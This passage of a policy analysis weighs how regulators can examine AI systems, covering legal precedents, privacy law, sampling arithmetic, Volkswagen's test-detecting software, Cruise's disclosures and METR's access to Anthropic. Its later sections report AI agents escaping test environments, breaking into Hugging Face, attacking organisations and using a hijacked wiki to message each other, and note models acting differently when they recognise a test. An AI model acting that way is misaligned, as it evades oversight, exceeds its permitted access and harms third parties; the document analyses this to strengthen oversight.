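Leaving the only copy with the company can also be risky, because the insurer might delete a version or go bankrupt. The insurer could deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian while another organisation held the key, so that a thief would have to break into both to read it.

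This would protect the woman's notes less well, because they may fill only a few pages and an official who reads them on a screen can remember or photograph them. The regulator would have to limit who could open the notes as well as where they were stored.

### Secrecy also protects the supervisor

If a supervisor does nothing after finding that an assistant encourages reckless investments, the public may never know. Outsiders cannot distinguish a supervisor that found no problem from one that found a problem and ignored it.

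On 28 April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own supervision of the bank, together with examination letters and other documents that it would normally have kept secret. They showed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The public could therefore see that examiners had noticed many of the problems but had failed to make the bank fix them.

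But the Federal Reserve chose which documents to release, and released them only after the bank had failed. If supervisors are making the same mistakes at another bank today, its customers have no such documents. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the OCC now proposes to end the special protection of its supervisory information after 25 years. This would help historians, but a letter written in 2026 could stay secret until 2051, long after the officials responsible had left.

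Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, must publish their results, even if the platform's data never leave a secure processing environment. Other people can then criticise their methods, and the platform's users can learn what they found. But a researcher studies one set of data for one project, while a supervisor needs engineers to keep talking to it for years, so it could not publish everything they said.

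The FDA publishes its warning letters to drug companies after removing trade secrets. An AI regulator could likewise publish which versions it examined, what it found and whether the company corrected any fault. It could delay publication by a few weeks if hackers might otherwise exploit the fault. Users need to know which assistant has the problem, so figures for the whole industry would not be enough. An independent auditor should also be able to read the full files, as the GAO can when it reviews the FDA.

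### Which protection suits which secret?

The table also includes two measures from other regimes: limits on how officials may use information, as with airlines' flight data, and the removal of names and other details.

| Protection | Developer's weights and methods | Business customer's data | User's private content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' duty of secrecy | Discourages leaks but does not stop hackers | The same, if the duty covers companies not under examination | Keeps the content from the public but gives the user no say |
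| Trade secret law | Fits well, and may bring compensation | Fits data with commercial value | Hardly applies |
| Limits on use | Can stop officials from using the methods to help a competitor | Can stop officials from using claim files in an unrelated inquiry | Can stop officials from using a private remark against the user |
| Examination without copying | Fits best | Fits well | Reduces the risk of theft, but officials still read the content |
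| Removing names and details | Does not work for weights | Often works for claim files | May remove what explains the system's behaviour |

None of these protections gives the user control. A trading firm can contest a subpoena, a platform can ask for changes to a researcher's request, and Monsanto could sue the government. But the woman might never learn that an official had read her notes, so she would have no chance to object.

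Under the US Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, a federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally notify the customer, who can then challenge the request in court. The Act exempts bank supervisors who see the records while examining the bank, which is reasonable when an examiner glances at one loan among thousands to check the bank's arithmetic. But an examiner of the woman's assistant would be reading about her life, because her notes partly determine how the assistant behaves. The law could at least require the regulator to log who opened her notes, tell her afterwards, and never use them against her.

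## Can a regulator look into individual users' adapted systems?

To learn how an assistant behaves after months with its users, a regulator may have to open the memories it keeps about them. This raises two problems that seldom occur together in older industries. The records are people's private conversations, and there are millions of separate memories, any of which may contain a fault the others lack. Drug inspectors read patients' charts, but those patients signed a form that mentioned the inspectors when they joined a trial, and bank supervisors review only a few hundred models.

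In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable government searches. Police who want evidence of a crime normally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if they show good grounds for the search. Regulators have more freedom, but how much depends on the industry and on whose records they want.

### Searching a junkyard without a warrant

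On 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he dismantled cars and sold the parts. New York law required such businesses to have a licence and keep a record of their stock, and it let police inspect the record and the stock during working hours. Burger had no licence and no record. Without a warrant, the officers copied the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that some were stolen.

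In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), six of the nine judges upheld the inspection. They reasoned that people who enter a "closely regulated" business know that officials will want to look around, so they can expect less privacy there. But an inspection without a warrant must still meet three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants. Stolen parts, for example, pass through a junkyard quickly.
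- The law that authorises the inspection does the job of a warrant. It tells owners to expect inspections, and it limits when and where officials may inspect and what they may look at.

Lawmakers could probably write such a law for the insurer's claims agent. It might let the supervisor test the saved weekly versions every three months, on the insurer's systems, and look at nothing else. Insurers already need licences and are used to examinations.

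AI developers have no such history, but the court has left some room for new industries. In *Burger* it repeated an earlier remark that it would be absurd if nuclear power plants could never be inspected without a warrant merely because the industry was young. The same reasoning might apply to a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon, though it is less clear that it would apply to one whose assistant gives poor advice about savings.

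*Burger* is also limited as a justification because it concerns the privacy of the business owner, who chose to run a junkyard. The woman with the assistant has not entered a regulated business, and the notes are about her.

### Hotel guests and Airbnb hosts

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show the register on demand. It held that a business must have a chance to put its objections to someone neutral before it faces a penalty.

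This need not slow officials down much. The court pointed out that an officer could use an administrative subpoena, often a simple form, without first showing probable cause. If the officer suspected that the hotel would alter the register, he could guard the register until the hearing. He could also ask a judge for a surprise inspection warrant without telling the hotel.

The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, like junkyards. The judges disagreed, saying that in 45 years the court had put only four industries in that group: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as narrowing the exception for such industries. A law on AI would therefore be legally safer if it let the developer object before handing over users' memories, as long as the developer had to save a copy first.

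In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring home-rental sites to send it a monthly report on every short-term rental in the city, whether or not anyone suspected the host of breaking the law. The report would include the host's name, address, telephone number and email, the number of nights and the fees. Airbnb alone handled more than 700,000 bookings there in 2016.

In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y*, Judge Engelmayer (2019) blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the companies would probably win and called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". The city had previously sent Airbnb and its rival HomeAway only 15 subpoenas about particular buildings or hosts, and had not shown that it couldn't keep using them. It mainly argued that having all the data would make enforcement easier. Engelmayer wrote that the same logic would let a city collect every patient's records every month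 to look for fraudulent medical bills.

This was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, but a demand for a monthly copy of every user's memory would face the same objections. A demand for a few thousand memories, for one stated purpose, looks more like an ordinary subpoena. Officials would still have no reason to suspect anything about the users they chose, so they would have to explain why they couldn't just follow up complaints. Their best answer is that people don't complain about faults they haven't noticed. For example, a user may be pleased with a bad decision that an assistant flattered them into making.

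Data Protection Report's *Companies' right to privacy* (2019) points out that the ruling rested on the companies' privacy rights, not the hosts'. If Airbnb had been willing to send the data, the hosts could not have used this reasoning to stop it.

### Whose notes are they?

Customers had a weak position because US courts have long held that people give up their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily hand to a company. The U.S. Supreme Court limited that rule in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026.

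Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones nearby. Google first supplied an hour of locations for 19 phones, without names. The police picked nine of these and received two hours of locations for each. They then picked three and received the users' names, including Okello Chatrie's. The judges decided by six votes to three that the police had searched Chatrie's private information, even though Google held it and it covered such a short period. They compared the location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them.

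The case concerns police and phone locations, so it does not settle what a safety regulator may do with an assistant's memory. But WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will be more likely to protect other stored material if users treat it as their own or if it reveals their personal activities. The woman can read and edit part of her assistant's notes, and they reveal more about her than two hours of her movements would, so she would have a good claim to protection. The people whose files trained the insurer's agent would probably have a weaker claim, because those files are the insurer's business records, and the court did not overturn an older decision that gives customers no such protection for their bank's records.

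A search is legal only if it is reasonable, and the court left a lower court to decide whether this one was. Justice Jackson thought it was not, partly because the police decided whose data to request next without going back to a judge. According to WilmerHale, the police had first asked for data and account details on all 19 phones, and accepted less only because Google insisted. A regulator could copy the three steps, which start with anonymous data and end with a few names, but somebody independent should approve each one.

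The Stored Communications Act of 1986, a federal law, also limits a regulator's access. It bars certain online services from giving customers' information to the government unless the customer consents or officials follow set procedures. Officials generally need a warrant for stored content, which would be hard to get for a regulator that is not investigating a crime. If the Act covers assistants' memories, either Congress would have to write an exception or the regulator would have to rely on users' consent.

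That consent might mean little. New York's law let rental sites treat continued use as agreement to share data with the city. Engelmayer was not ready to reject this, because the companies' privacy policies already made users accept possible disclosure to governments. A developer could put a similar sentence in its terms of service, and the woman could consent without reading it.

### What European law asks

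In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies, regulators and researchers use information about identifiable people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act (DSA) in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The final version, which the board adopted on 17 September 2026, has no section on access for vetted researchers, but the general principles apply to them too.

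Anyone who uses personal data needs a *lawful basis*, one of six grounds in the GDPR. RPC's *EDPB clarifies interplay between the Digital Services Act and the GDPR* stresses that a company must identify one for each activity the Act requires. Suppose an official demanded the stored memories from 3,000 users' adapted systems. The developer could rely on its legal obligation to hand them over, and the official on a public task set out in law. A university researcher who received the same memories would need her own basis. Because consent is only one of the six grounds, none of the three would necessarily have to ask the users for it.

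The data must also be necessary for the purpose, and the intrusion must be proportionate to it. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA/GDPR interplay* (2025) says that the Act grants no "free pass" to process personal data. For example, the EDPB accepts that a platform's duty to protect children can justify using personal data if the platform can show that it needs the data. But that duty alone does not justify estimating a user's age and storing the result permanently.

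The same reasoning could make it harder to obtain a history of an assistant's memory. An examiner needs old versions of the notes, but a developer that keeps every version stores more about its users than the service requires. A general duty to reduce risks might not justify keeping them all. Lawmakers would have to specify which versions the developer must keep and for how long, and forbid it to use them for anything except examinations.

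The GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sex life. To use such data, a company or official needs a lawful basis and a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains safeguards. The woman's savings do not get this extra protection, but a note that she sold shares to pay for cancer treatment would. An assistant may record financial and health details in the same sentence, so a regulator cannot easily request the financial notes without the sensitive ones.

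The EDPB also says that a platform that identifies systemic risks will probably have to write an assessment of the dangers to people's privacy. The Commission and the Digital Services Coordinators must consult data protection authorities when a case raises questions under the GDPR. Consultation may add delay, but those authorities have relevant experience, and the GDPR already lets them obtain any personal data they need for their own tasks. European law therefore allows officials to read an assistant's memories in some circumstances, but they must justify each use.

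### Should officials read them?

Supporters of access can argue that tests on invented users miss faults that arise only from one person's notes. The developer already stores the real notes, and its software reads them every day. Officials would be checking the company's product, not the user's conduct. Without outside access, the company alone decides whether its assistant is harming people.

Opponents can reply that if users know an official might read their notes, some will stop confiding in the assistant, perhaps including those who most need help. Officials may also find new uses for the data. New York's law did not stop the city from sharing hosts' details with prosecutors, and Engelmayer worried that regulators would "troll these records" for violations by people nobody had suspected. Users' notes also describe friends and relatives. The brother who complained to the regulator probably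 appears in his sister's notes, and she cannot consent for him.

The objections are strongest against people reading the memories, and a regulator can learn a good deal without that. It could have software run test questions on frozen copies of the memories, inside the developer's systems, and report only the scores. Officials would then read only the memories that failed. Automatic testing still uses personal data, and a US court might still call it a search, but it exposes far fewer users' personal information to officials.

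### The order for 20 million conversations

The closest real case is a private lawsuit in which The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's answers to users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to reconsider the order. He thought some users might want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

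OpenAI (2025) describes the next stage in a brief to the court. The company compresses old conversations and must unpack them before it can search them, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample. The news organisations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI expected to search this sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the news organisations asked for all of it, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

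According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing court order limited what the news organisations could do with the material. Wang considered conversations relevant even if they had nothing to do with news, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what else people do with ChatGPT.

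OpenAI objected that the users were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to protest. Its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove medical details, finances or trading strategies. OpenAI also complained that the court had let the New York Times withhold its own staff's conversations with OpenAI's models, which contained the same sort of material.

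OpenAI proposed a narrower method. The news organisations' own expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations involved their work, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these by searching for matching text. For the rest, it would use *classifiers*, programs that label conversations by subject, so that the news organisations could learn what people used ChatGPT for without reading what they wrote. OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting to disclose less, but its proposal deserved a fuller answer than it seems to have received.

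In early December Wang refused to reconsider and ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to the claimants in a related class action. Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, so OpenAI had to hand over all 20 million conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under this lenient test, OpenAI had to show that Wang had made a clear mistake, not just that another judge might have given privacy more weight.

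The news organisations won access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations at a time when no vetted researcher had received any data under the Digital Services Act. Their access weakens any claim that these conversations are too private for outsiders to see at all. But the case does not establish what a regulator may demand, because it relied on the duty of a party to a lawsuit to produce evidence relevant to the dispute.

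### Why removing names protects a memory less

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users. It had replaced each user's name with a number, so anyone could read all of one person's searches together. Two New York Times reporters soon identified one of the users, as OpenAI reminded the court.

A single conversation often reveals little about the user. A request for a soup recipe, for example, might show only that they like leeks. If nothing links that conversation to the user's others, removing their name may be enough to protect their privacy. An assistant's memory, however, is designed to link conversations, and it gathers the most important facts about a person from months of them into one record.

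Suppose the woman lives in a town of 100,000 people, and her notes mention that she is a teacher, divorced last year and has twins. If 1 person in 50 is a teacher, about 2,000 people in the town fit the first fact. If 1 in 100 divorced last year, about 20 of those remain. If 1 in 50 has twins, the expected number of people who fit all three facts is 0.4. The calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated, which is not quite true, but it shows how a few ordinary facts can single someone out. A neighbour who knew these things would recognise her and then learn everything else in the notes.

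The developer could disguise the details instead of deleting them. It could turn the teacher into a nurse in another town, then check that the assistant still gave the same advice. If it did, officials could study the disguised version. This would fail when the revealing detail also causes the fault, for example if the assistant encourages the woman because the failing business belongs to an old friend.

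The GDPR may also cover disguised notes, because information remains personal data if the person who holds it could reasonably work out whom it describes.

### How many memories must a regulator test?

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of an assistant's users. A user chosen at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such users are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one case, the regulator must choose *n* large enough to bring that probability down to 0.05:

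*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For rare faults the answer is close to 3 divided by *p*. The last column of the table shows how many people the fault would affect if an assistant kept a memory for each of 159.1 million users, the monthly figure OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in the EU.

| Share of users affected | Memories to test | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.6 million |
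| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 159,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1,600 |

If a regulator tests 3,000 memories and finds no fault, any fault probably affects fewer than 1 user in 1,000. On a service with more than 100 million users, that could still be more than 100,000 people.

The formula assumes that the regulator chooses users at random. Volunteers are not a random sample, because people with something to hide may not volunteer. Choosing conversations at random and then testing the systems' memories behind them would include too many heavy users, whose systems may also have the longest memories. The regulator would do best to draw account numbers itself, at random, from the complete list.

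The formula also assumes that the test always detects the fault. If it detects only half the cases, the regulator needs about twice as many memories, or nearly 6,000 for a fault that affects 1 user in 1,000. If the test also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of sound memories, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms alongside about three real cases, and officials might have to read all 33 people's notes to tell them apart.

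Finding one case of a fault is also much easier than measuring how common the fault is. To estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, the regulator would need to examine about 96,000 memories.

Bank supervisors never face numbers like these, partly because a single model may cover many thousands of loans. When examiners correct the model, they correct the capital figure for all of those loans, whereas correcting one user's notes affects only that user. An official who spent an hour on each memory would need almost two years to review 3,000 and about eighteen years to review 30,000, so software would have to do most of the reviewing. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used 40 test requests. Putting the same requests to 3,000 frozen memories would produce 120,000 answers, which another model could sort before any person read one.

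Tests with invented users can reveal bad rules for taking notes. Random checks of the memories stored about real users are therefore most useful for finding faults that depend on combinations of facts the testers didn't think to invent.

### Looking where trouble is likely

A regulator can reduce these numbers by choosing users who are more likely to have a problem. Suppose the fault affects 1 user in 10,000, and everyone affected is among the 1 per cent who ask about investments. Within that group it affects 1 in 100, so the regulator needs to examine 299 memories instead of almost 30,000. Far fewer people lose privacy, and officials can spend more time on each case.

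To find the investors, however, somebody has to sort everyone's memories by subject. A classifier can do this without a person reading them, but it will miss some users. The woman may have told her assistant that she wanted to help a friend's restaurant through the winter, without ever using the word "invest". If the developer writes the classifier, it also decides which users the regulator never sees. A regulator that keeps choosing people with debts or mental illness will read the notes of vulnerable users more often than anyone else's.

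A targeted sample also reveals nothing about the users it leaves out, which was part of the dispute over OpenAI's conversations. Searching for newspaper text would have found the copying but not shown what people did in the other conversations, and OpenAI's classifiers would have given only an outline. Even so, at the lowest estimated rate of relevant conversations, a random sample of about 300,000 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The full 20 million should contain hundreds, which helps the news organisations study how the copying happens, but handing over the full set exposes far more users.

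Regulators could combine the two methods by sampling at random from both investors and other users. If they know the size of each group, they can weight the results to estimate a rate for all users. The sample of other users must not be too small. Even if regulators find no fault among 1,000 of them, the fault could still affect up to about 3 in 1,000 of all users outside the investor group, which would be far more people than all the cases among investors.

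Sampling other users' memories cannot resolve the brother's complaint, because it cannot show what the assistant told his sister. The regulator should ask her for permission to examine her assistant. If she agrees, it can test a frozen copy with and without the notes about the business, and most of the legal difficulties disappear. If she refuses, it could test the assistant with volunteers or invented users whose notes resemble what her brother described. It should need much stronger evidence than his word to open her notes against her wishes.

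## How far does access still depend on the company's cooperation?

A law can let officials examine a system, but the company's staff still prepare it for the test, find the records and answer the questions. German banks understated risk in models that their supervisors had approved, and the FDA learned of Ranbaxy's false records from a former employee. Two cases from the car industry show how officials can run a test or hold a meeting and still be misled.

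### Volkswagen passes the test

Before selling a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer must show the EPA that the car's exhaust is clean enough. In the standard test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds with the car on rollers in a laboratory, while instruments collect the exhaust. Volkswagen programmed its diesels to detect a test from signs such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and to turn down the pollution controls the rest of the time. Regulators could see what the cars emitted during a test, but not that the software was doing this.

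In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. The group expected American models to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers put portable analysers in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them over five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and hills. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount, and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

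The BMW stayed at or below the limit on most of the same roads, so the routes were not impossibly demanding. The Volkswagens also passed laboratory tests by the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, so they were not simply broken.

The study did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions had caused the high readings, and in December 2014 it announced a recall of about 500,000 cars to change their software. California tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen later admitted that one software update, which it had presented as an improvement, had made the cars better at detecting tests.

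The road tests had shown the regulators where to look, but Volkswagen explained the gap only after they refused to approve its diesels for the 2016 model year, which meant it could not sell them. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers than on the road. The company formally admitted this on 3 September, almost sixteen months after the study came out. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It also admitted that about 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents.

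AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

### Cruise shows a video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

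Cruise had a recording of all this, and its staff met several agencies the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, received the complete recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

Cruise disputed this account and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that Cruise's staff had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials in several meetings from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging, but none of them mentioned it. The firm found no proof that they had intended to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

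Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also left out the dragging. The company agreed in 2024 to pay that agency $1.5 million. It also paid California's utilities commission $112,500, and paid a $500,000 fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The payments totalled about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt more, because Cruise could no longer run its taxis in the city where it had built its business. Its chief executive resigned within a month of that loss.

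Regulators relied on both Volkswagen and Cruise to show them the information that mattered. Volkswagen's engineers had built a deception into the product, while Cruise may only have hoped that officials would not ask.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI developers have recently begun to give outsiders more access, mostly by choice. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The study did not cover any adapted deployment, but an examiner of one could easily face the same terms of access.

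METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and read internal data on computing power, staffing, the use of AI and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

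METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from METR's report, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended significantly on it.

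METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave a figure of 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

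Access to unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Evidence from the unreleased models makes it more likely that the acceleration is lasting.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

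| Subject | What a reader can examine | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster progress has become | The estimate from the index, and how it changes with the method | Internal measures that METR considered more informative |
| Why it has become faster | METR's reasoning and accounts from interviews | Estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved |
| Whether it will continue | METR's statement that it found no obvious bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
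| How Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and other work | That METR planned to check this and Anthropic dropped the check | The division itself, on which METR reached no conclusion |

METR saw the material behind the first three rows but could not publish it, so a regulator bound to secrecy might safely have read the same files. For computing power, in the last row, the examiners themselves did not get to finish their check.

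Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary, Brinsa reports. His reason is plausible, since a rival could copy a training method after reading about it, but the company still decides which secrets justify withholding evidence about its own conduct. Redactions mattered less when METR examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions.

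METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version. The public report described a significant speed-up from AI that was still less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to twofold.

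The line mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, more than three months later.

### Is METR a supervisor?

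In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer host outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

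METR's published work suggests that these ties have not stopped it from criticising companies. Besides disagreeing with Anthropic over the August report, METR (2026) had concluded in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff. But Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot cancel its supervisor's visit, whereas METR needs an invitation. METR also notes that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access. By contrast, the NTSB was able to cut Boeing off from an investigation's evidence.

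Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Developers therefore do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An evaluator's judgement about AI risk is harder to repeat than a laboratory's measurement of an impurity in a tablet, so readers lose more when the evidence behind the judgement is redacted.

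### The Commission's questions

The European Commission has legal powers over AI developers, and two incidents from the summer of 2026 are the first test of those powers. In both, AI agents left the environments in which companies were testing them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations.

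The Commission's AI Office first looked at documents that the two companies had disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU.

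*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

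The second reading better explains the word "development", which would otherwise add little. The companies can answer that an exemption for testing means nothing if it ends whenever a test goes wrong. A court may have to decide, and its decision could depend on whether the models were already on sale.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could begin in December or January, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

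Whatever the courts decide about research, the Commission could start asking questions only because it knew something had happened, and companies do not always disclose incidents. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did.

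An exemption for testing would be especially awkward for systems that keep learning. The insurer retrains its claims agent every weekend and uses the new version from Monday. If insurance law had an exemption for research data like the one in US drug law, each version might count as research for a day or two and as a product for the rest of the week. The insurer could then try to withhold failed tests and rejected versions. A better access rule would cover all testing of a system that already makes decisions about customers.

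### Which remedies would work on an adapted system?

Volkswagen's regulators needed measurements from ordinary driving, and an insurance supervisor could get something similar by secretly submitting invented claims. Suppose it sends 500 claims to the agent openly, as a test, and the same 500 through the insurer's website under invented names. The agent refuses 40 in the test and 70 on the website. If chance again reverses the decision on 5 per cent of claims, the two totals would typically differ by about 5, so a gap of 30 is very unlikely to be luck. Nor can it be due to differences between the claims, since the same ones were sent both ways.

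The supervisor would have to send both sets in the same week, so that the same version handled them, and spread out the secret ones so that they looked like ordinary business. Unlike the cars that the engineers in West Virginia tested on the road, the agent would learn from the invented claims when it was retrained at the weekend. The supervisor should therefore reveal these claims on Friday, so that the insurer could remove them before retraining and recover any money it had paid out.

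Secret tests would work less well for the woman's assistant, because a new account has no memories. If she agreed, the regulator could instead test a frozen copy of her assistant and compare its answers with the logged answers she received to similar questions. Updates to the shared weights could also cause differences, so the test would need the weights from the day of each conversation.

Original records would have solved the DMV's problem with Cruise if the DMV had asked for the file itself rather than a showing. It should also have specified a period of time, such as everything the taxi recorded until someone switched it off, because a request for "the collision" lets the company decide when the collision ended. The insurance supervisor should likewise ask for every decision, test and correction from a given week, rather than the records the insurer thinks are relevant to refusals. For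 an assistant, the records should include the notes it retrieved for each answer.

Penalties for incomplete answers are harder to design for adaptive systems. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, and the FDA can treat a drug as illegal if the factory's operator obstructs an inspection. Both rules work best when the company knows the answer. Cruise's staff knew that the taxi had dragged the woman, but the insurer may give an incomplete answer in good faith because it does not know what its agent learned last weekend.

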